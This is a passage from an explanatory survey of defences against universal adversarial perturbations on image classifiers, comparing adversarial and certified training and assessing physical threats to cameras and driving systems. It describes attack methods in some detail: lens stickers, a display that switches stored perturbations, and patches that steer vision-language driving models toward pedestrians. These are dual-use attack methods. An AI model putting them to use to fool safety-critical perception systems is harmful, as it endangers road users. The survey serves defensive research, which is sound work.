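Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the stored perturbations, which stay the same while the weights change. This could happen in the four-image example, where a network trained only with d = 1 would learn to label the dogs correctly at that value but would have no training signal to correct its labels for the cats at d = −1.

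### A perturbation that changes during training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep a single perturbation v throughout training but update it along with the weights. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Add the current v to every image and adjust the weights to lower the average loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to v, and move every value of v by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss.
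3. Cut back any value that now exceeds the budget.

If v starts at zero, each of its values is always −ε, 0 or ε, and can switch between −ε and ε in two batches, so the perturbation can keep up with the network as it changes. When Shafahi and colleagues instead moved v in proportion to the gradient, the updates hardly raised the loss, and the trained network was much easier to attack.

This procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training because it needs two gradient computations per batch. A low-cost version gets both gradients from one computation. These are the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

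| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a shared attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one-step attack | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-input, seven-step attack | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The network trained on seven-step per-input attacks loses only about one percentage point of accuracy under the shared attack, less than the universally trained network does. It still does worse overall because its clean accuracy is lower. Its training also took about four times as much computation as universal training.

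Universal training requires little enough computation to use on ImageNet. With a budget of 10/255, a shared attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. Universal training lowered clean accuracy to 49.5% but raised accuracy under attack to 42.0%. The version that uses less computation did noticeably worse on ImageNet, with 28.3% accuracy under attack.

The protection is mostly limited to shared perturbations. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 image separately, accuracy fell to 17.2% on the universally trained network in the table and to 2.6% on a similar network trained with a different rule for updating v.

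### Small groups that share a perturbation

Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes only once per batch can keep up with the network's changing weights. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch. It splits the batch into groups and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find one perturbation for each group. With groups of 64, a batch of 128 images needs two perturbations.

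If each group held one image, this would be per-input training. As groups grow, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on more images at once, so the worst average loss falls towards the loss under one perturbation shared by all images. Worst-case accuracy rises with set size for the same reason. The group loss is always an upper bound on the shared loss, and larger groups tighten the bound. The training objective is a weighted sum of the group loss and the clean loss, and the weights control how much clean accuracy the defender gives up.

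The computation takes no longer than per-input adversarial training with the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for the 2016 defence.

To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest shared perturbation that caused 75% errors, on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest perturbation found |
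|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Groups of 64 | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Groups of 64 | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Groups of 32 | No loss | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Groups of 32 | 72.74% | 25.6 |

On CIFAR-10, per-input training came within about 5 units of these results at the same clean accuracy, and groups of eight did no better than per-input training. Most of the protection therefore comes from adversarial training itself, and large groups add a moderate amount.

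The choice between per-input and shared training mattered more for the network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Mummadi and colleagues trained one version each way, with similar performance on clean images, and looked for the smallest perturbation that made 95% of the pixel labels match those of another scene. When each image had its own perturbation, the required size was 11 after per-input training and 5.9 after shared training. When all images had the same perturbation, it was 62.5 after per-input training and 111.7 after shared training.

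A plausible explanation for this trade-off is that a per-input attacker can weaken the edges and textures in a particular image, while a universal attacker doesn't know where those will be and can only add new patterns. Shared training would therefore mainly teach a network to ignore added patterns.

### One perturbation per class

A single perturbation usually harms some classes much more than others, so training against it gives the network few hard examples from the other classes. In class-wise universal training, Benz and colleagues keep a separate perturbation for each class and update all of them along with the weights. In the four-image example, the network could then train on the cats with d = −1 and on the dogs with d = 1.

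They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, again with a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a shared attack:

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 20.9% | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% |
| Per-input | 83.8% / 82.6% | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% |
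| Universal | 93.7% / 88.5% | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% |
| Class-wise | 93.6% / 93.0% | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% |

Much of the improvement came from birds, cats, deer and dogs, the classes on which the universally trained network was weakest. Benz and colleagues describe the wide CIFAR-10 network as almost immune because its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points under attack. But they used a single attack algorithm, so the 94.8% accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy.

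### Democratic Training

Unlike all the methods above, Democratic Training (Sun et al., 2025) doesn't compute shared perturbations during training. It is based on Sun and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy of a network's deep layers.

The defender starts with a finished network and a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training set. For each batch:

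1. The defender applies softmax to the outputs of one deep layer, which gives positive numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The layer's entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).
2. The defender alters each image in small steps, within the budget, to make this entropy as low as possible.
3. The defender adjusts the weights to reduce α · (loss on the altered images) + (1 − α) · (loss on the clean images), where α is between 0 and 1.

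The alterations differ from image to image and have no target class. They are meant to imitate the effect of a universal perturbation on the deep layer, so that the network learns to rely on many features, not just a few dominant ones.

Sun and colleagues repaired seven networks in this way, taking an average of about 19 minutes per network. They attacked each network with eight targeted universal perturbations. Average accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. Accuracy under attack after repair ranged from 43.1% for a VGG-19 on ImageNet to 89.4% for a MobileNet that recognises sign-language letters.

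These figures overstate the protection, because the perturbations were fitted to the networks before the repair. An appendix reports fresh attacks on six of the repaired networks. Their average accuracy was about 79% on clean images, 66.5% under the old perturbations and 48.6% under the new ones. Between the old and new perturbations, the share of images that received the attacker's target label rose from 2.6% to 23.6%. In the worst case, a ShuffleNet that recognises 101 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 38.5%.

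Untargeted perturbations also remained more of a problem. The same perturbations changed an average of 90.7% of the labels before the repair and 30.0% afterwards, but they still changed 55.9% for VGG-19. Sun and colleagues think this is because untargeted perturbations don't lower the entropy as clearly.

They also compared Democratic Training with other defences, using targeted attacks on six networks:

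| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 66.5% | 2.6% | −2.2 points |
| Brief per-input adversarial training | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| Training on stored perturbations for a known target | 47.6% | 22.3% | None |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
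| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 points |

TRADES is a stronger form of per-input adversarial training. Selective feature regeneration adds layers meant to repair the features a perturbation has damaged. DensePure denoises the image several times with different random seeds, classifies each result, and returns the most common label.

TRADES and DensePure kept accuracy under attack higher than Democratic Training did, but they lost more accuracy on clean images. Democratic Training is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs to preserve clean accuracy or has only a few images. The poor result for brief per-input training is not strong evidence against adversarial training in general, because Sun and colleagues limited it to the same small set of images. Longer adversarial training did much better in the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues.

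### CITRUS: training for a guarantee

Adversarial training relies on perturbations that an attack happens to find. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the loss, so that a verifier can later prove more about the network. The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with an interval for each pixel value, which together form a box around the image, and computes the interval of possible outputs for each neuron, layer by layer. At the end, it has a lowest possible score for the correct class and a highest possible score for each rival. The loss is:

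ln(1 + the sum over rival classes of e^(highest rival score − lowest correct score))

The intervals are quick to compute but loose. If two neurons each lie between 0 and 1, IBP allows their difference to be anywhere from −1 to 1, even if they always rise and fall together. Training against such loose bounds restricts the network heavily and lowers its clean accuracy.

SABR, a method from 2022, reduces this problem by running a per-input attack on each image and then applying IBP only to a small box around the result. These boxes cover some of the most dangerous perturbations, but not every allowed one.

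CITRUS, by Xu and Singh, adapts this idea to shared perturbations. A shared perturbation that defeats only one image does little harm, so they concentrate on perturbations that defeat at least two. If such a perturbation defeats image i, it must also defeat some other image j. To protect image i, it is therefore enough to train it against perturbations that defeat other images. For each batch, which contains five images in their experiments, CITRUS does the following:

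1. It runs a per-input attack on each image, which gives the perturbations v₁ to v₅.
2. For each image xᵢ, it draws a small box around xᵢ + vⱼ for each of the other four images j, but not around xᵢ + vᵢ.
3. It computes the IBP loss for all 20 boxes, adds these losses together and adjusts the weights.

The four-image example shows why leaving out an image's own perturbation helps. Suppose a batch contains cat A, which fails when d is −0.5 or less, and dog B, which fails when d is 0.5 or more. The attack finds a value near −1 for A and one near 1 for B. SABR would train the network on each image with its own value, so the network would have to change. CITRUS swaps the values, and the network already labels A correctly near 1 and B correctly near −1, so these two images change it little. If the batch instead contains cats A and C, both perturbations are near −1. CITRUS then trains on both cats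 near −1, as it should, because one shared perturbation could make the network misclassify both.

Xu and Singh derive this approach from an upper bound on the shared loss, but the small boxes only approximate that bound. RACoon, one of the verifiers described earlier, provides the guarantee after training. Xu and Singh compute certified accuracy on sets of five images and average it over the whole test set, so their figures can't be compared with results for larger sets.

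| Dataset | Budget | SABR, clean | SABR, certified | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.23% | 98.37% | 99.27% | 98.41% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.75% | 95.37% | 99.04% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.24% | 65.38% | 83.45% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.38% | 41.57% | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.85% | 21.53% | 35.62% | 26.27% |

CITRUS has the higher clean accuracy in every row. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is almost 11 points higher than SABR's, and its certified accuracy is 1.7 points lower.

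Another experiment confirms that omitting these boxes keeps clean accuracy higher. When Xu and Singh added each image's own box to the training, clean accuracy at 8/255 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The main practical disadvantage is training time, which was almost 20 hours at this budget, compared with about 4 for SABR on the same hardware.

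### Why attacks and proofs rank defences differently

Xu and Singh also certified networks with adversarial training. The table combines their scores for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the attack results from the papers on universal and class-wise training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input | 87.25% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 91.6% | 0.87% |
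| Class-wise | 94.91% | 94.8% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | Not reported | 39.88% |

By attack results, class-wise training is the best of the first three and nearly perfect. By certified accuracy, all three are almost worthless. (The clean accuracies match those in the earlier papers, but the certified scores may belong to retrained copies of the networks.)

If both figures describe the same network, the universally trained network's worst-case accuracy is between 0.87% and 91.6%. Loose proofs are only one reason for this gap. Separate attacks on each image reduced accuracy to 2.6% on the universally trained network with 94.28% clean accuracy, so no correct proof that treats the images separately could certify more than 2.6% for that network. Fooling only five images at once is similar to attacking each one separately, so even an exact verifier might give a score well below 91.6% on sets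 of five.

Zeng and colleagues compared defences on sets of 100 images, at two budgets. The attack columns give the lowest accuracy that any of three universal attacks achieved:

| Training | 16/255, attack | 16/255, certified | 80/255, attack | 80/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.62% | 0.33% | 26.46% | 0% |
| Per-input, one-step | 98.87% | 27.33% | 79.22% | 0% |
| Per-input, multi-step | 98.82% | 30.67% | 95.13% | 0% |
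| Universal, one-step | 98.82% | 24.00% | 96.68% | 0% |
| Universal, multi-step | 98.89% | 28.99% | 97.50% | 0% |
| IBP | 98.59% | 95.66% | 94.83% | 40.67% |

The captions for both budgets, including the one in the appendix, label these results as CIFAR-10, but this is probably a mistake because the numbers fit MNIST much better. All the networks have clean accuracies between 96% and 99.2%. In Xu and Singh's experiments, IBP training gave a clean accuracy of 48.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 97.67% on MNIST at 0.3, which is close to 80/255. Zeng and colleagues also certified 0% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design at only 3/255, and they describe ordinary CIFAR-10 networks as very vulnerable even at 1/255.

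Another discrepancy is that the text states that universal training can give higher certified accuracy than per-input training at the larger budget, but the results list 0% for both.

At 16/255, the networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack, but their certified accuracy ranges from almost zero to 95.66%. At 80/255, multi-step universal training has the highest accuracy under attack, and IBP comes fourth out of six, partly because its clean accuracy is about 3 points lower. However, IBP is the only network with certified accuracy above zero.

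The certified score depends on how easy a network is to analyse as well as on how robust it is, so two networks that behave identically can get different scores. The running example computed d as ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d), and with fixed straight lines the proof certified 0% for images A and B. A network could also compute d as ReLU(d + 1) − 1. This gives the same output for every d from −1 to 1, but the ReLU is always on, so the proof needs no approximation and certifies 50%. The true worst-case accuracy is 50% for both networks.

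IBP training pushes a network towards this second kind of structure, since it rewards tight bounds on every neuron. Being easy to certify doesn't make a network safer, but a high certified score is still valuable because it rules out very low worst-case accuracy, which attacks alone can't do. At 16/255, the IBP-trained network's worst-case accuracy is at least 95.66% on the certified images. The ordinary network's could be anywhere from 0.33% to about 98.6%, so it might be much worse than the IBP network or slightly better.

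Attack scores have the opposite weakness. They can overstate robustness, because they depend on which attacks the researcher tries. At 80/255, two of the three attacks left the one-step per-input network with about 98% accuracy, which would have put it among the best networks, but the third reduced its accuracy to 79.22%. An untried attack might also lower the accuracy of one of the universally trained networks.

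### The cost in clean accuracy

How much clean accuracy a network loses depends mainly on whether the defender wants resistance to known attacks or a proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, universal and class-wise training reduce clean accuracy by about 1 to 2 points, while per-input training reduces it by 8 to 11. Mummadi and colleagues found some extra robustness with no loss of clean accuracy, though tripling the size of the perturbation needed for a 75% error rate reduced clean accuracy by about 3 points.

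The defence lowers clean accuracy more on harder datasets. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-100, class-wise training lowers it by 4.8 points and per-input training by 21.4. On ImageNet, universal training lowers AlexNet's clean accuracy by 6.9 points, from a much lower starting point of 56.4%.

Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy far more. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the CITRUS network labels 63.12% of clean images correctly, about 30 percentage points fewer than the networks with universal training. Some of that difference may come from its smaller, simpler design. The loss also shrinks quickly at smaller perturbation budgets, and CITRUS reaches 83.45% clean accuracy at 2/255.

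At 8/255, a defender therefore has to choose between higher measured accuracy and a higher proven minimum. The universally trained network still labelled 91.6% of images correctly under the strongest shared attack that Shafahi and colleagues tried, far more than the CITRUS network labels correctly with no attack. But the universally trained network's proven minimum accuracy is below 1%, compared with almost 40% for the CITRUS network.

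## Physical and deployment tests: when a shared perturbation is the realistic threat

Training against shared perturbations usually reduces a network's clean accuracy less than training against per-input ones, so a defender needs to know which kind of attacker to expect. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that per-input attacks depend on assumptions that often fail in practice. The attacker must know the image in advance, compute a perturbation for it in real time, and combine the two exactly. A universal attacker avoids the first two requirements by preparing one perturbation beforehand.

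Timing is a serious obstacle to per-input attacks on a moving camera, because at 30 frames per second a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) timed several such attacks on driving models, using a powerful graphics card. The fastest took 0.14 seconds per image, or about four frames. The paper's own attack, AFM, which makes its changes hard to see, took about 6.7 seconds, or 200 frames. Applying a stored universal perturbation takes almost no time during the attack, as *TOG* (2020), a paper on real-time object detectors, points out.

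The AFM researchers reply that an attacker doesn't need to alter every frame. In a driving simulator, they attacked one frame in ten, and the car completed an average of 17% of its route, compared with 100% without an attack. But at 30 frames per second, attacking every tenth frame leaves a third of a second to make each perturbation, and AFM needs about 6.7 seconds. They also suggest altering a single frame at a critical moment, such as just before a junction. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 93 metres in 6.7 seconds, so the camera would have a different view by the time the perturbation was ready. The perturbation would then have to work on an image it wasn't made for, as a universal one does.

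### A sticker on the lens

An attacker with brief access to a camera can put a sticker on its lens, and every later image is taken through the same sticker. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, tested this with coloured dots printed on transparent sheets with an office printer.

A camera can't focus on something so close, so each small dot becomes a large, faint, blurred spot in the picture. The fine patterns of a digital attack are therefore impossible. Li and colleagues described the effect on each pixel value with this formula:

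new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · γ

Here γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel, which decreases with distance from the dot's centre. The researchers photographed scenes with and without printed dots and adjusted the formula's settings until the simulated spots matched the real ones. The attacker could then choose only each dot's position and one of ten printable colours. The search placed one dot at a time, trying every colour at 2,025 positions and keeping the best combination, then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

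Each sticker had six dots and was meant to make a ResNet-50 network give objects of one class the label of another. Li and colleagues fitted the stickers to ImageNet photographs, then filmed real objects through them from many angles and distances. These are the results for five videos of 1,000 frames each:

| Object | Target label | Correct | Target label given | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
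| Keyboard | Mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

On average, the network classified 27% of frames correctly and gave the target label in 53%. The results don't include videos without a sticker, so we can't tell how many of the errors the stickers caused. Unusual angles also cause errors, and this network mislabels 36% of ordinary ImageNet street signs. The target labels are better evidence of the stickers' effect, because the network almost never labels a clean picture of a keyboard as a mouse, or a street sign as a guitar pick.

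A thousand frames of one keyboard are also much less informative than photographs of a thousand keyboards. When Li and colleagues added simulated stickers to ImageNet test images, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for keyboards with the "mouse" sticker and from 64% to 32% for street signs with the "guitar pick" sticker. The effect is still large, but smaller than in the videos.

The same sticker changes different pixel values by different amounts. If α is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.76, while a black one rises from 0 to 0.06. The sticker therefore applies the same operation to every image, but it doesn't add the same v. We can still define worst-case accuracy as the lowest accuracy over all the stickers that the attacker could print, but a proof about x + v doesn't cover it.

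*The Translucent Patch* describes a similar sticker for hiding stop signs from YOLOv5, a program that locates objects in a picture. Average precision for stop signs, a score for how reliably the program finds them, fell by 42.47% in digital tests and 42.27% in physical ones. The close match suggests that simulation can predict a sticker's effect well if researchers model the camera carefully. The program still detected other objects well. Both stickers target one class, so overall accuracy would hide much of the damage.

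### When the perturbation shifts or fades

A sticker may end up slightly crooked, and its contrast may change with the weather. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh therefore look for perturbations that keep working after such changes. Let τ be a random transformation, such as a rotation by up to 20 degrees, and let u be the perturbation. The attacker now solves:

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of the average fooling rate of τ(u), over random τ

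The researchers transform the perturbation but not the image. Each transformed perturbation is still shared, because they add it to all 1,000 test images.

Their main score is the robust success rate, which is the share of random transformations after which the perturbation still changes more than 60% of labels. These are some of the results, with 738 random transformations for each set:

| Network | Transformations | Standard universal perturbation | Robust UAP |
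|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | Small shifts | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | Rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | Rotation up to 2° and slight shear | 42.7% | 96.1% |

These figures are not fooling rates, because a perturbation that changed 59% of labels after every rotation would score 0% despite doing a lot of damage. The score also averages over transformations the attacker can't control, whereas worst-case shared accuracy assumes the attacker can place the perturbation exactly.

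Xu and Singh count only transformed perturbations that stay within the budget, so each one is itself an allowed shared perturbation. Accuracy under any one of them, or averaged over all of them, therefore can't be lower than worst-case shared accuracy. A certificate for the ordinary worst case remains valid for these perturbations, though it may understate accuracy.

Xu and Singh didn't have the equipment to print high-resolution stickers, so their image results are all digital. In their only physical test, they transmitted radio perturbations to disrupt FIRE, a system that predicts the quality of a wireless channel at a base station. The robust perturbation lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the prediction by a median of 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for a standard universal perturbation and 1.84 for random noise. The standard perturbation was hardly better than noise, which supports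 their claim that a digital attack result can overstate the danger in the physical world.

### Printed patches and altered image streams

An attacker who uses a printed patch controls part of the scene and doesn't need to touch the camera. The print never changes, but its position, size, angle and lighting in the image do, so it doesn't add the same values to the same pixels in every frame. It also affects only the frames in which it is visible. A patch test needs to vary all of these conditions, and worst-case accuracy under a shared addition doesn't measure accuracy against a patch.

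An attacker who can alter the camera's data comes closest to the mathematical definition of a universal perturbation, because they can add exactly the same values to every frame, apart from any clipping at black and white. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, used a device placed between a USB camera and an object detector to inject such a perturbation.

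But an attacker with this much access could also tailor the perturbation to each frame if the device's hardware were fast enough, since the device receives each frame before the detector does. The attacker might also replace the picture altogether. *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras*, by the car-security company PlaxidityX, describes efforts to replace a car camera's live stream with recorded video. An attacker would use a small perturbation here mainly to avoid notice.

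An attacker who wants to avoid notice may also be unable to use the most damaging perturbation. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) proposes universal perturbations to solve the timing problem, but warns that adding them to every frame can make the system misclassify every action in the video. The researchers therefore designed a perturbation with a more selective effect.

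### Recent tests on driving systems

Most recent tests on driving systems don't measure accuracy under one shared addition:

| Test | Setting | What the attacker adds | Same addition to every image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | Recorded video, simulated and real | A faint pattern | Yes, within one recording |
| AFM | Simulator | A new pattern for each attacked frame | No |
| Roadside patches | Simulator | A poster on a bus shelter or billboard | No |
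| Small robot cars | Physical cars | Per-input perturbations, among other attacks | No |

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, attacked three networks that turn camera images into steering and speed commands. They looked for one perturbation for each of 14 recordings of city driving. The average steering errors for the three networks were 29.2, 25.6 and 3.5 degrees. These attacks had full access to the networks and recordings, but a real attacker would need a perturbation that also works on a drive that hasn't happened yet. The tests also used fixed video, so a wrong steering command didn't change the next image.

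A simulator can include that effect. *AD²* (2026) counts traffic violations in simulated drives in traffic, with camera attacks at every time step or at intervals. Traffic violations are closer to what a passenger cares about than the share of wrong outputs. In the AFM simulations, one competing attack reduced route completion to 0%, but only because the car never moved. AFM let the car travel further and made it drive off the road more, which is more dangerous.

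Vision-language models, which combine image analysis with written reasoning, are also vulnerable in simulation. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three such driving systems. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car keep going towards a pedestrian, and in another, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it turn into a barrier. When used on a different system, patches were 73% to 91% as successful as on the one they were made for, and they still produced the intended output in 65% to 79% of frames. An attacker therefore might not need to know which model a car uses.

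In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small, cheap robot cars. They computed a separate image perturbation for each input, using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, so the results don't show how well a car would withstand one stored perturbation reused across inputs.

Fooling a camera may also not be enough to steer a full-size car. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told The Drive that it compares camera, radar and lidar and follows the majority. This helps more with obstacles, which all three can detect, than with the text on a speed-limit sign, which radar can't read. But Mobileye says it also checks signs against maps and the behaviour of other cars.

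### Attackers who can adapt

The strongest objection to relying on accuracy under a shared perturbation is that an attack tailored to each input lowers accuracy much more. The universally trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section kept about 92% accuracy under a shared attack but only 17% when each image had its own perturbation. Xu and Singh acknowledge in their paper on CITRUS that their method could give users "a false sense of security" if per-input attacks are feasible.

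Such attacks are feasible when the attacker supplies the image. Someone who uploads a fake photograph to a website can spend hours altering it to get past a detector. The timing argument applies mainly to live cameras, and even there it depends on current hardware.

An attacker can also adapt without computing new perturbations during the attack. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, a device that puts a small transparent display in front of the camera. The attacker prepares one perturbation for each type of traffic sign, and the device selects which one to show using a second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS tracker with a map of signs. Han and colleagues chose stored perturbations because they doubted that current portable hardware could compute new ones in time.

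EvilEye makes the class-wise attack described earlier practical because the attacker knows which class is coming. In indoor tests with miniature signs, it made a classifier mislabel every frame in moderate light and 89% of frames in the brightest light. Han and colleagues also simulated 1,000 routes with about 100 signs each and found that switching perturbations caused significantly more errors than using one for all signs. Worst-case accuracy under one shared perturbation would therefore overstate a network's accuracy against this device.

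### Pixel budgets and real disturbances

The usual budgets don't describe physical attacks well. In the sticker example above, the white pixel changed by 0.24, or about 61/255, more than seven times the common limit of 8/255. But the sticker can't produce the fine patterns that this limit allows. Han and colleagues also note that small changes to individual pixels don't survive display and capture by a camera. Worst-case accuracy at 8/255 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy with a sticker.

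Other disturbances change each picture according to its content instead of adding a fixed pattern. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and dim light lowers the values of bright pixels more than dark ones. A faulty sensor may add a fixed pattern, but nobody chose that pattern to cause errors, so worst-case accuracy may be far too pessimistic.

There is also little evidence about how often such attacks happen. None of the studies above documents anyone using a universal perturbation against a working system outside research. Han and colleagues mention fatal failures of perception systems but present them as accidents. These papers aren't surveys of incidents, and an attack could go unrecognised, since Li and colleagues expect people to mistake their dots for dust. Still, the case for preparing against shared perturbations is currently based on experiments and on what attackers could plausibly do.

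### Which measure fits which attacker?

If a defender can't rule out tailored attacks, per-input robust accuracy is the safer measure, because it can't exceed shared accuracy for the same images and budget. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the attacker can control:

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the image and has time to alter it | Per-input robust accuracy |
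| A device adds one stored pattern to every frame | Worst-case shared accuracy |
| A device switches between stored patterns for different objects | Worst-case accuracy for each class separately |
| A sticker covers the lens | Lowest accuracy over all printable stickers, with tests for misalignment |
| A printed patch appears in the scene | Accuracy with the patch at realistic positions, sizes and angles |
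| A stealthy attacker wants errors on only a few classes | Worst-case accuracy on those classes |
| A sensor is faulty and there is no attacker | Average accuracy under realistic examples of the fault |
| The classifier controls a vehicle | Collisions and other driving errors under whichever of these attacks applies |
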